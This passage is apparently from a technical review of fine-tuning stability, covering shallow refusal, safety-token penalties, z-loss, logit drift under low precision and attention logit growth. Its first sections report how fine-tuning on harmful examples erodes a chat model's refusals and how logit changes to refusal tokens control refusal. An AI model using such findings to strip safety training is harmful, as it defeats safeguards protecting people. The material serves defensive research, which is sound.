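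Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the loss, the gradient and the departure from the starting model were all largest at the first few tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The factor π⁺π⁻ would produce roughly this slow start and steep middle.

Qi and colleagues also saw large gradients at the first token positions when fine-tuning on harmless data. Chat models often begin ordinary answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training examples start directly with a summary or a database query. Replacing these openings takes large updates at the first positions, and they suggest that these updates disturb the refusal openings as a side effect. On Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarize, attack success was already 22.1% after ten steps and rose only to 25.5%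 after more than 600.

#### A constraint on the first five tokens

To test whether protecting the opening would protect refusal, they replaced cross-entropy at each position t with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ / pₜ⁰))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), pₜ is the current probability of the correct token, and pₜ⁰ is its probability in the starting model. The gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2σ(−βₜ log(pₜ/pₜ⁰)). This multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks as the correct token becomes more probable. With βₜ = 2, it falls to 0.4 once the probability has doubled and to 0.02 once it has risen tenfold. With βₜ = 0.1, a tenfold rise still leaves it at 0.89. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn freely except at the opening.

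When the constraint was concentrated on the opening, attack success after training on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Position mattered, since βₜ = 0.1 everywhere gave 86.2%, while βₜ = 2 everywhere gave 0.5% but left the model hardly able to learn. After training on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the model with βₜ = 2 everywhere solved only 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% for the version that concentrated on the opening.

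On harmless data, however, a simpler change explains much of the benefit. The constrained runs also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs in the main comparison did not. Qi and colleagues separated the two in an appendix, which gives these attack success rates:

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
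|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Warm-up alone preserved refusal almost completely on Samsum, while the constraint alone had almost no effect. Either was enough on database queries. The constraint was essential only on harmful data. These results are good evidence that the opening tokens matter when the training examples directly demonstrate compliance. For harmless data, they suggest that the size of the first few updates may matter more than any particular constraint.

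Training can make refusal less shallow. Qi and colleagues also trained the chat model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When they started the model's answer with five harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% without this training.

#### Boosting fifty safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* chose its safety tokens by comparing two models' predictions instead of picking them from stock phrases. The safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered harmful questions, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B was then run over the same answers. At each position, the paper measured how much more probable every token in the vocabulary was under the safety-trained model. It averaged these differences and kept the 50 tokens with the largest averages. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and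 "assistant".

They then changed the logits of these 50 tokens at every step while the pretrained model answered harmful prompts, and repeated the experiment with random tokens. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Change to the logits | 50 safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Set to −1,000,000,000 | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every unboosted token by e⁵, or about 148. Adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would not have changed any token's probability, so the experiment directly shows that relative logits can control refusal.

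This is weaker evidence that refusal depends on these particular tokens. The safety tokens include some of the most common words in English, while most randomly sampled tokens are so rare that the model seldom chooses them even with a boost of 5. A fairer control would use random tokens of similar frequency. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which studies how a model's layers produce refusals, comes closer to this because half of its 16 control vocabularies have output weights similar in size to those of the refusal words. Boosting "I" and commas at every step could also make the text incoherent, and an incoherent answer may be counted as safe.

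Blocking the 50 tokens had a much smaller effect than boosting them. Without "I" or "cannot", the model still gave safe answers to 58.5% of the harmful prompts. Because the experiment used the pretrained model, it doesn't show how much a safety-trained model relies on these tokens.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also tracked the tokens while fine-tuning the safety-trained model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Their average probability on harmful prompts fell together with the model's safety. A separate plot shows a sharp fall in their raw logits at the first four positions of the answer. Part of that fall could be a shift common to all logits, which has no effect on refusal, but the fall in probability can't be, because a common shift leaves probabilities unchanged.

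#### Measuring refusal from the first token

Other researchers already measure refusal in a way that cancels the common shift. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses

G = log Σ(refusal openers) exp(z) − log Σ(compliance openers) exp(z)

Adding the same constant c to every logit adds c to both terms, so it cancels. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) instead compares the refusal openers with all other tokens, and the constant cancels there too.

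How well the opening words predict refusal depends on the model and on which words are measured. In the audio study, all 300 refusals by Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" as the refusal score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, but a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only 76% of the time. A constraint that perfectly preserved the probability of "I can't" could therefore still fail to prevent some loss of refusal.

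### How the penalties act on the logits

A penalty's gradient shows which logits the penalty pushes and in which direction. The table compares the gradients of STR, two kinds of KL divergence penalty, and z-loss. Here p and p⁰ are probabilities in the current and starting models, qᵢ is token i's share of the probability within the set of safety tokens, and Z is the softmax denominator, Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

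| Penalty | Gradient at the logit of token i | Does it push against a common shift? |
|---|---|---|
| STR | 2λ(zᵢ − zᵢ⁰) for safety tokens, 0 for others | Yes |
| KL divergence within the safety tokens | λ(qᵢ − qᵢ⁰) for safety tokens, 0 for others | No |
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | λ(pᵢ − pᵢ⁰) | No |
| z-loss | 2λ(log Z)pᵢ | Yes |

A penalty can push against a common shift only if its gradient entries have a nonzero sum. The gradient of each divergence penalty is the difference between two distributions, so its entries always sum to zero. For STR, the sum is 2λ times the total change in the safety tokens' logits. If the logits of three safety tokens have all moved by c, the sum is 6λc, and the penalty pulls them back toward their original values.

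For z-loss, the gradient summed over the logits is 2λ log Z. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) derives this gradient and shows that adding c to every logit raises log Z by exactly c. The paper uses a slightly more general penalty, λ(log Z − k)², where k is a fixed target that is usually zero. When log Z is positive, z-loss pushes down each logit in proportion to its token's probability. When the model is about to refuse a harmful prompt, the most probable token is a refusal opener, so z-loss would push that token's logit down the most.

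*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* restricts its KL divergence to the safety tokens but doesn't specify whether it rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities to sum to 1 within that set. Rescaling seems likely, because the penalty stayed small on ordinary mathematics examples. Without rescaling, it would be large wherever the safety tokens were improbable, which is most of the time. With rescaling, the penalty preserves the balance between "I" and "cannot" but doesn't increase if both lose probability to "Sure". The method also multiplies the reference probabilities by each token's safety score, so qᵢ⁰ in the table is weighted towards the highest-scoring tokens and the penalty isn't zero even before training.

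Training changes the logits only by changing the weights, and Kim stresses that the same logit gradient can produce different weight updates in different models. Because prompts share these weights, penalizing a common shift in the logits on training text could change the relative logits on another prompt. The penalty might therefore affect refusal, even though the common shift itself does not.

### What STR guarantees

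Two examples show how poorly the STR penalty can reflect changes in the refusal probability. In both, the model starts with logits of 5 for "I", 3 for "Sure" and 1 for a third token. In the first, fine-tuning lowers every logit by 50. In the second, it raises "Sure" to 8 and leaves the other logits unchanged. STR constrains only "I", and all penalties have λ = 1.

| | Logits | Probability of "I" | STR penalty | KL divergence over the vocabulary | z-loss |
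|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Every logit lowered by 50 | −45, −47, −49 | 0.87 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,012 |
| "Sure" raised by 5 | 5, 8, 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.3 | 65 |

Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the STR penalty is thousands of times larger than a typical cross-entropy loss. Raising the logit for "Sure" nearly eliminates the refusal, but the STR penalty stays at zero. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary matches the change in behaviour, since it is zero in the first case and positive in the second. A divergence between distributions renormalised over the safety tokens would be zero in both cases, because "I" is the only safety token. The z-loss rises in both cases, but far more in the first, which is harmless.

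The case with "Sure" is less contrived than it may look, because adding the same amount to every logit can cancel the STR penalty for a change in relative logits. If a model could set every logit freely, it could fit the training data arbitrarily closely, then shift all the logits equally to return the logit of "I" to its original value. This shift would leave cross-entropy unchanged and reduce the STR penalty to zero, whatever the probability of "I" had become. With three safety tokens, a penalty of zero fixes the ratios between their probabilities but not their combined probability. A KL divergence of zero within the safety set would guarantee the same thing. STR also fixes the absolute level of the tokens' logits, which has no effect on what the model writes.

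Real models can't set every logit independently. Llama-2-7B computes its 32,000 logits from a list of 4,096 numbers, so holding three logits in place restricts how those numbers can change, which also restricts many other logits. That may be why STR protects refusal in practice, and why constraining random tokens also helped in Bach and Tran's control experiment. But the penalty alone doesn't guarantee this protection, which depends on the model's weights. Bach and Tran don't report the probabilities of their safety tokens or the logits of compliant openers such as "Sure", so we don't know how often other logits rose while the constrained ones were held in place.

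Even the guarantee on raw logits depends on λ. Bach and Tran used a λ of 0.1 for the commonsense tasks, where STR raised accuracy. By the earlier limit of 1/(2λ), a safety token that is never the correct answer could settle up to 5 below its original logit on the training text. A drop of that size relative to the other tokens would cut its odds by a factor of about 148. The penalty in that experiment therefore constrained the safety tokens fairly loosely. It constrained a large common shift much more strongly, since shifting all three safety tokens by 50 would still incur a penalty of 750.

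Two small changes to STR would separate these effects. The first would penalize changes in each safety token's log-probability instead of its logit, which would ignore common shifts but respond when "Sure" overtakes "I". In the example above, that penalty would be 8.4 instead of zero. The second would subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before applying the usual penalty. This would remove STR's penalty on common shifts and change little else, because raising one token's logit among 32,000 hardly moves the average. If STR still rescued accuracy at ranks 32 and 64 after the second change, penalizing common shifts could not be what stabilized training.

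## Output logit drift and z-loss

STR can stabilize training by resisting common shifts only if those shifts can destabilize it. Cross-entropy doesn't depend on common shifts, so the instability must have another source. Research on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from raw text, suggests that the source is rounding.

### How logits drift without a push from the loss

A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state h, a list of numbers computed from the text so far, by an output matrix. The matrix has one row eᵢ for each token i, called the token's output embedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of eᵢ and h. The average logit is therefore μ · h, where μ is the average row. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) bases its method on this identity. If μ grows and h points along it, all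 the logits move together.

Plain gradient descent never changes μ. The cross-entropy gradient for each row is h times the gradient at that token's logit. The logit gradients sum to zero, so the row gradients do too.

Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Frequent tokens have different gradient sizes from rare ones, so Adam rescales their rows differently and the updates no longer add up to zero. If Adam acted directly on the logits in the toy example, its first step would move each logit by the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. "I" and "The" would fall by η, "Sure" would rise by η, and the average logit would fall by η/3.

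Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) traced the drift to this property of Adam. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) add that higher learning rates make each of these steps larger, and longer runs give them more time to accumulate. In their runs, the logits grew more in both cases.

### Why drift does harm

Shifting all the logits by the same amount would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512.

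Rounding large logits therefore erases the small differences that determine the probabilities, and the exponentials in softmax magnify the error. An error of 0.5 in one logit changes that token's odds by a factor of 1.65. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with a logit of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but bfloat16 rounds 128.5 down to 128, which gives all eleven tokens a probability of 0.091. With logits of 0.5 and 0, there would be no rounding error.

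Rounding also creates an exception to the rule that common shifts don't affect refusal. Adding 300 to the toy example's logits gives 302, 301 and 300. Bfloat16 can't represent 301 and rounds it to 300, which raises the probability of "I" from 0.665 to 0.787 and lowers that of "Sure" from 0.245 to 0.107.

### Z-loss

Z-loss adds the penalty λ(log Z)² to the training loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. A token's log-probability is its logit minus log Z, so the penalty is zero when the logits equal the log-probabilities. Logits can meet that condition for any probability distribution, so z-loss can limit their size without preventing confident predictions.

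The penalty is weak at its usual coefficient. When log Z is 100, it adds 1 to the loss, and its gradient entries sum to 0.02, whereas a single entry of the cross-entropy gradient can be close to 1. The penalty can still prevent drift because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy, so cross-entropy doesn't oppose even a small, steady gradient in that direction.

Z-loss became widely known through PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, although Kim traces it to Google's Mesh TensorFlow software from 2018. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reproduced output logit drift by training small models at very high learning rates. They used rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and controlled the attention logits with a separate normalization. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning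 rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training (100,000 steps by default). Models of every size had this problem when trained without weight decay, and z-loss solved it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

Z-loss has since become a standard precaution. Stollenwerk and colleagues list several recent models that use it, including the open language model OLMo 2 and the text-and-image model Chameleon.

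Z-loss has also helped outside language modelling. In *Purrception*, Matişan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with cross-entropy to choose among 16,384 codes for pieces of an image. Their larger models became unstable late in training, and adding z-loss with λ = 0.00001 prevented this in an otherwise identical run. The learning rate was only 0.0001 and the runs used weight decay, so z-loss can help even when the settings aren't extreme. But the evidence is a comparison of two loss curves, and the researchers hypothesized that logit drift caused the instability.

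### Centering the output embeddings

Stollenwerk and colleagues argue that z-loss treats a symptom whose cause is the movement of μ, the average row of the output matrix. Their alternative, μ-centering, subtracts μ from every row after each training step. This keeps the average logit at zero and has no coefficient to tune. A softer version, μ-loss, adds λ(μ · μ) to the training loss.

They also point out that z-loss responds strongly when one logit becomes very large but barely responds when one becomes very negative, because that token contributes almost nothing to Z. Z-loss also does not center the logits. With their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the penalty is zero when every logit is about −10.8, and it approaches zero if one logit is 0 and all the others go to minus infinity.

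To compare the methods, they trained models of five sizes on 13.1 billion tokens each, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The table shows each method's sensitivity to the learning rate, which Wortsman and colleagues define as the average gap between the final loss at each learning rate and the loss at the best one. Lower is better. Logit soft-capping is the tanh limit that Google's Gemma models apply to their logits.

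| Method | 16M parameters | 29M | 57M | 109M | 221M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.508 | 0.344 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.381 | 0.102 | 0.231 | 0.253 |
| Z-loss | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| Logit soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| μ-loss | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| μ-centering | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.061 |

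Z-loss was much better than no protection, but some of its runs still diverged at high learning rates. The two centering methods did better at every size. Stollenwerk and colleagues caution that chance affects which runs diverge, which may explain why weight decay beat z-loss at 57 million parameters. But centering beat z-loss too consistently for chance to explain the overall difference.

The usual z-loss coefficient of 0.0001 may also be too small. Of the four values tested, 0.1 was judged the best. The gain was slight in the largest model, where sensitivity fell from 0.109 to 0.101, and 0.0001 was better in the 29-million-parameter model. A coefficient of 100 performed very badly at every size. With μ-loss, any value from 0.0001 to 100 worked about equally well.

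### How the penalty reaches the weights

The effect of the z-loss penalty on the model depends on the output embeddings of the likely tokens as well as on its own value, because its gradient at the hidden state is 2λ(log Z) Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ. Kim shows that z-loss can reduce extreme values of log Z without changing how much the output matrix amplifies this gradient. In models that use the same matrix for input and output, the penalty also changes the input embeddings.

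Z-loss is also used in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Applying it to the router's scores limits rounding errors in the choice of expert. If the software averages the penalty over only the selected experts, the same λ can have a different strength for each routing decision.

Kim tested variants of z-loss on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older language models, in some tests by continuing their pretraining. With small coefficients, variants such as centering the output matrix reduced extreme gradients, and the models predicted text about as well as before. With large coefficients, there were trade-offs between prediction quality and the size of the updates.

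*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a practical version of this problem. Two implementations of z-loss gave the same penalty but different gradients, probably because of differences in precision. The discrepancy had no visible effect on cross-entropy or benchmark scores, but the OLMo 2 team still went back to the point where the runs diverged and retrained from there.

### Low precision and loss spikes

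Chen and colleagues tested whether drift is harmful because of rounding. They studied "time-bomb spikes", where a run looks healthy for most of training before its loss rises and never recovers. In the main experiment, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, at a peak learning rate of 0.1, and varied only the precision of the output layer.

Runs that used bfloat16 for both storage and calculation failed first, followed by runs that stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in bfloat16. All five seeds remained stable with 32 bits throughout the output layer. The logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, so growth alone wasn't enough to cause failure at this scale. This is the best evidence that rounding connects drift to instability, because the experiment changed the precision without stopping the drift.

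They also measured the rounding error directly, by recalculating the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden states. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Z-loss and μ-centering kept it small and prevented the failures in all five seeds. Replacing Adam with momentum gradient descent for the output matrix alone had the same effect. Momentum gradient descent averages recent gradients but, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale them for each weight.

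Chen and colleagues also trained larger models, with 404 million parameters, on 96 billion tokens. At the highest learning rate, every version that used Adam for the output matrix failed, even with z-loss or centering, while versions that used gradient descent with momentum for that matrix remained stable. Centering removes the average logit completely, so a shift shared by all logits can't have been the only problem in those runs.

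Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found a different rounding error that can itself cause drift. When the correct answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, which makes its gradient zero. The wrong answers keep tiny gradients, so the logit gradients no longer sum to zero. In small models trained on images or modular arithmetic, this made the average output row and the average hidden state grow exponentially in opposite directions, until an oversized update made the loss spike. Computing just the loss in 64 bits eliminated the spikes, as did subtracting the average from the logit gradients so that they summed to zero again.

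In a language model with 110 million parameters, however, computing the loss in 64 bits made the drift worse. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 498, compared with 183 when the loss was computed in 32 bits. The rounding error was present in this model, since roughly 4,000 of the about 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that the very uneven frequencies of words cause most of the drift in language models, and that the rounding error partly counteracts it.

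This result is compatible with the finding that higher precision improves stability, because the two experiments changed different calculations. Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the multiplication that produces the logits, whereas Liu and colleagues varied the precision of the loss computed from them. The logits can drift more when the loss is computed more precisely, but the same drift can be less harmful if the logits themselves are more precise.

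### Which way the logits drift

Researchers disagree about the direction of drift. Wortsman and colleagues saw the logits become very negative. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this in models of 19 million and 150 million parameters, first using PyTorch and then using the Google code on which the original experiments were based. The logits in their own language models drifted upwards, which they consider consistent with the results of Stollenwerk and colleagues.

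They suspect that the negative drift is specific to Google's software and chips, or depends on details that Wortsman and colleagues didn't describe. As support, they claim that only the technical reports of Google-related open models discuss the problem, but this is wrong, since the developers of OLMo 2 and Chameleon also adopted z-loss. The failed reproduction is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show which difference matters.

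The direction of a common shift makes little difference for z-loss and STR, because both penalties grow with the square of the shift. The direction would matter more if upward and downward drift had different causes, because a remedy tested on one might not work on the other.

### Whether STR works as a partial z-loss

STR resists common shifts much more strongly than ordinary z-loss does. On the commonsense tasks, where Bach and Tran set λ to 0.1, shifting every logit by c adds 0.3c² to the penalty when there are three safety tokens. The corresponding term for z-loss at its usual strength is 0.0001c², 3,000 times smaller.

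However, z-loss pulls log Z towards zero, whereas STR pulls the safety tokens' logits towards their values in the starting model. If those values were already large, STR would preserve them and their rounding errors. STR also gives log Z a floor, because Z can't be smaller than the safety tokens' contribution to it, but no such ceiling, because another token's logit can rise while the safety tokens' logits stay in place. The penalty in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* doesn't resist shifts common to all logits. If that method also prevented accuracy from collapsing at high ranks, resistance to these shifts would be unlikely to explain the benefit.

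#### Why large drift is unlikely in a LoRA run

The main problem with the z-loss explanation is that LoRA fine-tuning gives the logits little opportunity to drift. With the recipe from *DoRA*, training on Commonsense-15k takes about 2,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002. In the small-scale experiments, drift became a problem near the end of about 100,000 steps, at learning rates hundreds of times higher. Learning rates for LoRA and full training aren't directly comparable, but the small-scale runs were also about 35 times longer.

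LoRA also usually leaves the output matrix frozen. The average row μ then can't move, which rules out the process that causes drift in pretraining. The average logit μ · h can still change through the hidden state, but only within limits. Llama models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length and multiply it by learned factors just before the output matrix. If those factors are frozen too, no logit can grow indefinitely. Stollenwerk and colleagues concentrate on the output embeddings for a similar reason. These limits may still be loose enough to allow a harmful shift.

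No published study appears to have tracked log Z or the average logit during supervised fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, or to have tested whether z-loss improves fine-tuning or affects refusal. *Chronicals* (2026), a software framework for fine-tuning, offers z-loss with the usual coefficient of 0.0001 and gives −50 to 50 as the resulting range of the logits. This makes z-loss easy to try but doesn't establish that fine-tuning needs it. Kim's experiments with continued pretraining are closer to fine-tuning because they start from trained models, but they use general text instead of pairs of prompts and answers.

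#### The pattern of failures at rank 32

The accuracy collapse on Commonsense-15k also doesn't look like a numerical failure in the output layer. The table gives Bach and Tran's results by task, with the usual number of answer options for each. ARC-e is the easier counterpart of ARC-c, and OBQA is another set of science questions.

| Task | Options | Plain LoRA, rank 16 | Plain LoRA, rank 32 | STR, rank 32 |
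|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2 | 65.7% | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| PIQA | 2 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 66.0% | 63.7% | 67.2% |
| SIQA | 3 | 70.1% | 42.4% | 71.0% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 53.9% | 27.7% | 45.4% |
| ARC-e | 4 | 76.3% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| ARC-c | 4 | 61.2% | 41.0% | 67.5% |
| OBQA | 4 | 66.0% | 43.8% | 76.7% |

Between ranks 16 and 32, plain LoRA's accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points on the tasks with two options and by at least 20 points on every task with more. It beat STR on BoolQ and PIQA at rank 32. All eight tasks use the same output layer, so severe rounding errors there should have affected all of them. The pattern fits better with a model that had trouble choosing among more than two answer labels. The pattern is less clear at rank 64, where PIQA accuracy also fell, to 58.9%. Rounding could also do more harm when there are more options, so this evidence is suggestive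 at best.

#### A direct test

Centering the output matrix once, before fine-tuning, would be a simple test of the hypothesis. Llama-2-7B has separate input and output matrices, so this wouldn't change its input embeddings. With the output matrix frozen, the average logit would stay at zero throughout training, apart from rounding, without an added penalty. In exact arithmetic, plain LoRA would train the same way as before. If centering restored its accuracy at rank 32 over several seeds, rounding of shifted logits would be the likely cause of the collapse. If the accuracy still collapsed, STR must have prevented it in some other way.

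## Attention logit growth and attention entropy collapse

Language models also use softmax in their attention layers, and the logits there can grow until training fails. Llama-2-7b-chat has no built-in protection against this, so attention logit growth is another possible cause of plain LoRA's collapse on Commonsense-15k.

### From larger queries and keys to erratic gradients

An attention layer lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer consists of several parallel units, called heads. Each head multiplies a token's hidden state by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and by another matrix W_K to get a key. The attention logit between token i and an earlier token j is

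zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the logits for token i into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each earlier token.

Doubling the length of both the query and the key quadruples the logit. Wortsman and colleagues found that attention logits grew because queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. *QUEST*, a 2026 proposal for a different form of attention, describes a feedback loop behind this growth, in which a token whose key grows attracts more attention and so has more influence on the weight updates, which can lengthen the queries that attend to it.

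As the logits spread out, the attention weights concentrate on fewer tokens. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, track this with the entropy of each row of weights:

Ent(Aᵢ) = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

The entropy is log N when a token attends equally to N keys, and zero when all its attention goes to one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, give the logit range that such concentration requires. If one of N keys has a weight of at least 1 − ε, then

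max z − min z ≥ log[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε]

The bound holds because the other N − 1 keys share a total weight of at most ε, so the smallest weight is at most ε/(N − 1), and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. The table gives the bound for 1,000 keys.

| Weight on one key | Logit range required | Entropy if the other keys share the rest equally |
|---|---|---|
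| 0.001 (all equal) | 0 | 6.91 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.15 |
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 0.015 |

A logit range of 11.5 is therefore enough for attention to concentrate almost completely. Large logits don't guarantee this, however, because adding the same constant to every key's logit doesn't change this softmax either. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls roughly exponentially as the largest singular value of the attention logits' weight matrix grows.

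Once a head puts nearly all its attention on one key, the loss gradient at every logit is close to zero. For key j, that gradient is Aⱼ(gⱼ − Σₖ Aₖgₖ), where Aⱼ is the attention weight and gⱼ is the loss gradient with respect to Aⱼ. This makes it hard for training to shift the head's attention away from a bad key. Yet Zhai and colleagues observed large gradients during entropy collapse. A likely reason is that the gradient for W_Q is proportional to W_K, and vice versa, so when these matrices are large, they amplify whatever gradient remains.

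Large logits also make attention more sensitive to small relative changes when two keys have similar logits. With logits of 100 and 99, the first key gets 73% of the attention, and lowering its logit by 2% cuts that to 27%. With logits of 1 and 0.99, the same relative change shifts attention by less than one percentage point. A small weight update can therefore move most of a head's attention to a different key, which makes the loss jump.

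### Evidence from training runs

Zhai and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention causes instability by multiplying all attention logits by ten partway through training an image classifier. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although its accuracy stayed lower than without the intervention. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation, but a sudden tenfold jump is much harsher than gradual growth.

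Attention logit growth had already appeared in a vision model with 22 billion parameters when Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small language models by raising the learning rate. Without a remedy, larger models became unstable at lower learning rates. From the trend in small models, they predicted that a larger one would become unstable at a rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed it. *MERIT* (2025), which proposes an optimizer for large batches, derives a reason for this sensitivity to the learning rate. For small steps, the change in the largest attention logit is proportional to the rate.

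Sequence length also affects stability. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, Hajra (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on books, with attention heads of dimension 64. In bfloat16, training was stable with sequences of 512 tokens but diverged with 2,000 and 8,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, training on the longer sequences was far more stable, even though the logits grew. Low precision therefore seems to turn logit growth into divergence here, much as it does in the output layer.

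Hajra argues that the logits grow because a token usually depends on many of its neighbours. The matrix of attention logits has rank at most d, and reproducing a dense band of local connections within that limit requires larger logits as the sequence gets longer. In support of this, larger heads reduced the growth, as did restricting just one of the twelve heads to nearby tokens.

Zhu and colleagues found that attention can sharpen too early and leave a worse model even when training doesn't diverge. In a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters, the upper layers settled on sharp attention patterns before the lower layers had learned stable features. Early in training, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for only the upper layers' query and key matrices. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 26.80 to 26.30, and the model matched the ordinary run's final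 loss with 13% less data. Halving the learning rate throughout the model worsened perplexity to 31.42.

They also tried keeping the upper layers' entropy above a minimum, which helped only slightly. Low entropy may therefore be more a symptom of these layers learning too early than the cause of the damage.

Most of these risk factors are weak or absent in the experiments by Bach and Tran. Commonsense-15k consists of short questions and answers, and the lower layers of a finished chat model are already mature. Llama models use rotary position encodings, which Hajra found improve stability on long sequences. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, slowing query and key learning improved a Llama-style model's perplexity by only 0.02, mainly because its feed-forward layers multiply two signals together and so pass on less of an immature feature.

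### Remedies

The most common remedy is query-key normalization (QK-Norm), which rescales every query and key to a standard length and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If the factors are all 1 and the head dimension d is 128, no attention logit can exceed √128, or about 11.3. The factors can still grow, but *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest logit in a 400-million-parameter model rose slowly and then levelled off. Wortsman and colleagues used QK-Norm to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

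Normalization also discards the lengths of queries and keys. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that a query's length controls how sharp the attention is, and a key's length controls how strongly its token attracts attention. Their alternative encodes length in periodic features of bounded size, and it reached a lower loss than both ordinary attention and QK-Norm in models of 190 million to 7 billion parameters.

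Another option is to cap the logits before the softmax, but the queries and keys can keep growing behind the cap, so Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, shrank the weights instead. Kimi K2 is a trillion-parameter language model trained with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across its directions. In a smaller test model trained with Muon, attention logits passed 1,000. The team's method, QK-Clip, records the largest logit S in each head and, if S exceeds 100, multiplies both W_Q and W_K by √(100/S). For example, if a head reached 400, QK-Clip would halve both matrices, which brings the largest logit back to 100. Only a few heads needed this, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

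*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) suggests that a remedy has to act on the queries and keys themselves. It compared interventions applied at the same point in low-precision runs that were about to fail. Clipping queries and keys rescued both seeds, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Changing only how the softmax handled its maximum rescued neither, with final losses of 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the logits also worked, but only when the cap also reduced the gradients to the queries and keys.

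*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) limits how far one training step can move the logits by adjusting learning rates. It makes the learning rate for W_Q inversely proportional to the size of W_K, and the rate for W_K inversely proportional to the size of W_Q.

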